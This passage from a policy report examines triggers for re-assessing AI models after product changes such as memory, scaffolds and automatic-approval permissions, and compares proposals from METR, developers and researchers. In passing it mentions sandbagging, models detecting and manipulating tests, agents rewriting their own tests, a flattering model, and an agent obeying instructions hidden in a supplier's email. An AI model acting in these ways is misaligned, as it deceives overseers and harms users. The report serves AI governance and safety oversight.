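Anthropic's 2025 argument has another problem when applied to its own products. Anthropic allowed for improvements that a "moderately resourced group" could make without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. That limit reasonably describes what many thieves and customers could do. But Anthropic's own product team has both custom infrastructure and confidential information, so it might build an agent that improves on the model by more than Anthropic allowed for.

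### When the test underestimates the model

The starting score can also be wrong. Before their coding experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their scoring software on known correct solutions to 50 tasks. It marked 23 of them as failures because of faults in the software. They fixed the main faults, which would otherwise have lowered the model's score. In a dangerous-capability test, the same kind of mistake would make a model look safer than it is.

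A model might also do badly on tests on purpose (sandbagging). If OpenAI finds that a model can do this, it plans either to use a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

In the worked example, suppose the test understates the model's success rate by 8 points, so the model can really complete 48% of the tasks. The margin then runs out in month six instead of month ten. A second test in month six won't reveal this if it is also 8 points too low, because it will show 52% when the true figure is already 60%.

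Developers can reply that they don't need an exact score if they treat doubt as a reason for caution. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 for this reason. This is a good answer to uncertainty the developer knows about, but it doesn't help with a fault nobody has noticed.

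### Where the argument succeeds

The argument works best for deliberate misuse of a model that is well below the threshold. If a small, cheap model scored 5% on the hacking tasks in the example, it would need more than two years of the same monthly gains to reach 60%. Repeating the full set of tests for each new feature would waste time, even if the forecast were wrong by a factor of two.

The reasoning is also fairly convincing when the danger depends mainly on the model's knowledge. A scheduling feature, for example, doesn't add knowledge of how to grow a virus. Web search is a harder case, since ChatGPT agent did much better than o3 on some difficult biology questions that required searching the literature. A company could still cover search by including it in the original test.

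The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because they involve the kind of long computer tasks on which changing the scaffold can shift scores by 15 points or more. The same is true of automated AI research, where the main users are the developer's own staff, who can build a better scaffold as soon as they think of one. For both risks, a developer can still justify not reviewing a product change if the last test was recent and left a large margin, but not if the test is a year old and the margin was narrow.

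### Access as well as ability

The harm from misalignment, by contrast, depends partly on what the model can access. Wider access can raise the risk without changing the test score, as with the coding assistant's automatic approval.

OpenAI lists several claims that could support the safety of a misaligned model. One is that the model isn't capable of carrying out harmful tasks by itself. Another is that "restricted permissions" prevent it from causing harm. Testing the model can support only the claim about capability, so somebody has to check the permissions separately, and again when they change.

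A developer can reply that permissions don't matter if the model is too weak to commit serious sabotage even with full access. This is correct and covers many models, but it will cover fewer as they improve. In its current recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that a safety case may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects the case to depend more on access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the systems aren't inclined to deceive people.

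That change may already be under way. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like. At the time, crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models.

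Developers can also give a model broad access in a simulated environment and see whether it abuses that access. Such tests provide useful evidence about the model's behaviour, and they could cover permissions that no product has yet. However, Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that behaves well in a simulation might not do so with access to real systems.

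### Once a model has crossed a threshold

If a model has already crossed a threshold, no headroom remains and the argument no longer applies to that risk. OpenAI, for example, treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. For a new product built on such a model, the main question is whether the safeguards still work in it.

Karnofsky describes the work of deploying the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's staff had to build them into production systems and update those systems as the classifiers changed. They also had to decide which customers could have exemptions and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same checks. A product change could interfere with any of this without making the model more capable. For example, if a memory feature lets a user spread a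 dangerous project over a month of conversations, a classifier that examines one conversation at a time might miss it.

Anthropic's older policies addressed this problem more directly than the headroom argument does. In 2023, Anthropic required intensive expert testing of each way it offered a model at the higher risk level, such as through an API or with fine-tuning. In 2025, it required testers to attack its "generally accessible systems". It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within accepted limits, and to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

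Developers can fairly answer that not every product needs new safeguards, and that staff may review changes even when no formal trigger requires it. Anthropic has done a form of product review this way. According to Karnofsky, its Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many decisions across the company that could affect its protections against misuse, and met regularly with people from different departments.

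It didn't catch everything, though. The classifiers were missing from the contractors' platforms for eleven months. Checking that a classifier is running is much faster than a full capability test, so the time full tests take is a poor reason to skip the check.

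## What triggers have outside critics proposed?

Outside researchers have proposed triggers ranging from a quick test before a model gets a new tool to cancelling an agent's access whenever anything about it changes. Most would catch at least some product changes that current frameworks miss. The main trade-off is how many harmless changes they would also catch.

### METR's example framework

METR's example framework, last updated in November 2025, is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. While a model is in development, the developer runs light, possibly automated tests at set points, including at each doubling of effective compute, after each round of post-training, and "before granting the model new tools and other abilities". The developer also tests the model before giving more teams access to it or letting it run significant internal operations.

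Under METR's template, the developer repeats its full risk assessment whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances materially change, or when its reasons for accepting the risks materially change. It also repeats the assessment every six months for its most capable models, with exemptions close to those in the EU code. Most of the template comes from that code, but METR added "configurations" to the list. A default permission setting is a configuration in the ordinary sense, so a company would find it harder to argue that automatic approval falls outside the rule.

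The rule on new tools covers only development. Once a product is on sale, a new tool leads to a reassessment only if somebody judges the change "material", which the template doesn't define. The template does include a quarterly report on how the company uses its own models, and suggests covering the models' sensitive permissions and whether key commands need approval. Such a report would record permissions without anyone having to decide whether a change was material.

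METR doubts that the template matches the best current practice or would make the risks acceptable, and wouldn't recommend it if there were no regulations to meet. So the template is better evidence of how a company could meet its legal duties than of what METR would want in an ideal framework.

METR gives no cost estimates, but a full reassessment would clearly be expensive. It normally includes independent outside evaluators, and a developer can proceed without them only after making a real effort to find some, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. For agents, testers try different scaffolds and run the agent until its performance levels off or it has cost as much as a skilled person would.

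### Watching for a scaffold that rewrites itself

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to monitor "whether the scaffold is expanding itself", as well as whether the weights have changed. An agent would set off this trigger if it wrote a new tool and kept it, or changed how it divides up tasks, but not if it just kept retrying with the same tools. The trigger could catch a change that no product team launched. The authors also worry that an agent able to rewrite its own tests could make them easier to pass instead of improving its work.

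They don't specify how much expansion is too much or what a company must do about it. They also acknowledge that the check errs towards false alarms, because a scaffold can bring diminishing gains as it grows. Meta's Muse can build tools and edit itself, so a monitor of this kind might go off constantly even during ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

The case for the trigger also depends on their untested assumption that new scaffolding lets the same weights solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. That assumption is too uncertain to justify a compulsory full assessment, but it is reasonable grounds for logging the tools an agent writes, which would take very little effort.

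When an agent changes itself, a company may not have to repeat every test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the scope of the modification should help determine which earlier findings still apply. It also points out that after a bad change, a company can often restore an earlier version of code or a prompt, but the change can still influence the agent through memories and learned skills, even after the company has removed its source.

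### Should every change count?

The widest trigger comes from computer security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tying the credentials an agent uses to access other services to a digital fingerprint of its configuration. The fingerprint covers the system prompt, the model, the list of tools and the state of the agent's memory. If any of these changes, the credentials stop working until the agent is authorised again.

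This would catch a new tool immediately, even if the agent had installed it without telling anyone. But if 10,000 customers each had an assistant that saved five notes a day, the company would have to authorise its agents 50,000 times a day, mostly for notes about things like indentation. Software could grant the authorisations, but then nobody would be reviewing the changes in any useful sense. The paper acknowledges part of the problem when it says the fingerprint must treat ordinary language meaningfully. It also mentions a narrower alternative, in which only significant changes in capability require new authorisation.

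*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating a change as material only if it alters what an agent has the authority to do. A note about indentation wouldn't count, but automatic approval would, because the assistant could then run commands that used to need a person's consent.

This approach and capability tests are each strong where the other is weak. For example, if memory made an agent much better at hacking without giving it access to anything new, the agent's authority would not change, so a company would need a capability test to notice the improvement.

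### Safety cases for a particular deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines the system to include the AI models, the other software and the people involved. Under its proposal, the developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below some limit, such as 0.1%, for a fixed period. To run the system for longer, the developer needs a reassessment by regulators.

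The expiry date is itself a trigger. The broad definition also makes product changes hard to ignore. For example, if people approved an assistant's commands when the developer wrote its safety case, they were part of the system the case described. Making approval automatic changes that system, so the old safety case no longer describes it.

Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that writing out the safety argument makes it easier to see what follows when a safeguard stops working. They think safety cases are worthwhile for the highest-risk systems, but acknowledge several drawbacks. Developers have to keep records and turn them into an explicit argument, and those with poor risk management would have to improve it first. Regulators would have to review each case individually, which takes more work than checking whether a company followed a rule. Because the review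 is subjective, some inadequate cases might pass.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that much of the writing on safety cases for AI alignment focuses on the decision to deploy. In established safety engineering, a developer also has to show that it made careful decisions before and throughout deployment. Applied to products, this standard would make later updates a routine part of the safety case, so nobody would have to flag them as exceptions.

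### Fixed dates and incidents

A fixed testing interval, which Stelling and colleagues also favour, avoids most disputes about which changes are material. The company can predict the cost, but it has to test even when nothing has changed, and a dangerous feature can be in use for months before the next test.

Incidents can trigger an earlier review, and METR's template uses the EU code's rule on serious incidents and near misses. This trigger should cause few false alarms, but it works only if someone notices that something went wrong.

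A trigger based on incidents also depends on knowing why each incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. If a shopkeeper's agent wrongly orders four hundred boxes of candles, it may have misunderstood the request or obeyed an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. An investigator with only the order confirmation couldn't tell which, and so wouldn't know whether the agent's other users were at risk. The proposal doesn't itself require a new assessment, but it would make an incident trigger far more useful.

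### Who should rule on unclear cases?

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards. They want future standards to define clear triggers for deeper analysis and for involving outside experts. They leave the exact triggers to the standards' writers, so their proposal alone wouldn't settle whether a memory feature needs a review.

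*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a report for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, comes closest to proposing an independent ruling. It concerns highly advanced systems that a company uses internally. Before such use begins, an internal team would test the system, and an independent board would decide whether to allow its use. The board would also specify who could use the system and for what purpose, so later changes in access could go back to the board.

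The board could consist of outside experts or, if national security were at stake, government officials. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that its independence would depend on who could overrule or disband it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board. They limit the proposal to a small group of systems, so it wouldn't cover a memory feature in a consumer app. A company could use such a board for disputed product changes, but it would have to work much faster.

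*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors review material changes. An auditor's certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people get access. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would lose its full status until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would look at slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor settings continuously. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns auditors against overreacting and acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new certificate.

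### Agents built by other companies

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) calls on developers to publish system cards for agents as well as models. Launching an agent would trigger this requirement even if the model inside it were not new. The index reports that ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have such cards. But a card describes an agent at one point in time, so the rule would miss later updates unless developers also had to revise the card.

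Many agents also have no single company that could write a complete card. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, for example, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. Gringras argues against assuming that a model's standalone safety scores still apply once it is in a scaffold, and recommends testing the specific configuration. But two of the three scaffolds in Gringras's study made little difference on average, so many of these tests would probably find little.

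Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, count adding a scaffold as a modification of somebody else's model. They set out three options for governments:

- regulate the companies that make the modifications
- require the original developer to reduce the risks from them
- add no new rules, but clarify existing ones or issue voluntary guidance

Direct regulation could involve many companies. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models went from having more than 1,000 organisations as users in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modifications "surprisingly scarce", though they wrote before OpenClaw. They think it sensible to focus on highly capable models, but accept that someone could in theory make a weaker one dangerous.

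### The cost of too many reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough prices, which it describes as very uncertain. The lightest audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. At the lightest audit's prices, separate audits of the seven product changes in Anthropic's July 2026 release notes would have cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million. For a company of that size, the time of the few people qualified to do the work matters more than the money, a concern close to Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules.

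Broad triggers could also delay safety fixes, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the prompt of its flattering model. METR's clause on configurations, for example, applies equally to loosening a safeguard and tightening one. A sensible rule would let a company make an urgent fix immediately and review it afterwards.

A short check before any full assessment would avoid much of the waste. Suppose a company ships 100 product changes a year, two of which seriously increase the risk. If it spends a month assessing each one, it does 100 months of testing, 98 of them on harmless changes. If it instead spends half a day checking each change and fully assesses the ten most worrying, it needs 50 working days of checks and ten months of testing. This saves almost 90% of the work, but it is only as safe as assessing every change if both dangerous changes are among the ten.

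### How the proposals compare

The table applies each trigger to the hypothetical coding assistant's month-eight update and to three simpler cases. The answers are inferences from the triggers' wording, and the false-alarm estimates are rough because no proposal includes a measured rate.

| Trigger | Month-eight update | New agent on an old model | New permission default | Another company's scaffold | False alarms |
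|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material change, METR | Yes, if judged material | Yes, if judged material | Yes, if judged material | Only if the developer learns of it | Moderate |
| Self-expanding scaffold, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Only if the assistant builds itself tools | Only if the agent does so | No | Only if an auditor can see it | Many |
| Any change in configuration, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* | Yes | Yes | Only if the fingerprint includes it | Yes, if other services require the fingerprint | Very many |
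| Change in authority, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Yes, for automatic approval | Yes, if it gains authority | Yes | Only if its operator runs the check | Few |
| New setting or expired period, Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people were part of the case | Only if its builder needs a safety case | Moderate |
| Six-month interval | Late, in month twelve | Up to six months late | Only if testers examine permissions | Only if testers try it | Regular tests, needed or not |
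| Serious incident or near miss, METR | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only if someone reports it | Few |
| Internal use, Stix and colleagues | No, as a customer product | Only for internal use | Only if it breaks the board's usage policy | Only for internal use | Few |
| Lapsed certificate, *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yes, if a listed condition changes | Yes, if a listed condition changes | Yes, if listed | Only if the certificate covers it | Moderate |
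| Agent launch, Staufer and colleagues | Only if the card needs revising | Yes | Only if the card needs revising | Yes, if its builder publishes a card | Few |

Comparing the assistant's authority before and after the month-eight update would catch automatic approval with few false alarms. A light capability test would better show whether memory had made the assistant more dangerous. Running both would take far less work than a full assessment, and neither depends on a product manager recognising the update as significant. Another company's scaffold is harder to catch with any of these triggers, because the model's developer may not know it exists.

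### What developers and regulators have adopted

Some of these ideas are already in use. Microsoft and Naver have fixed intervals, though Anthropic dropped its own. The EU code and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both treat serious incidents as possible reasons to update a report. Meta's rule on tools and affordances is close to METR's material-change trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant agents that only OpenAI staff use, which is part of what Stix and colleagues wanted, but it leaves the decision to the company.

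A different part of the EU's AI Act also includes a way to limit false alarms. For high-risk systems that keep learning, such as some used in credit scoring, a company can define a range of permitted changes in advance. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the initial assessment then covers changes within that range, while an unplanned change that affects compliance requires a new assessment. The duties for credit scoring apply from December 2027. They wouldn't cover an ordinary coding assistant, but a frontier framework could use the same method to approve small changes to memory or tools in advance.

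The method requires good records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that if a company can't reconstruct which tools an agent chose and how its memory changed, it can't tell normal variation from a real change in behaviour. A legal test for "substantial modification" would then be "unmeasurable by design".

US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on agents that help process credit applications. The paper suggests that the bank save each change an agent makes to its own scaffold as a numbered version, then test and record that version before using it. An examiner could then see what changed and when, even if the bank had judged the change too small to matter.
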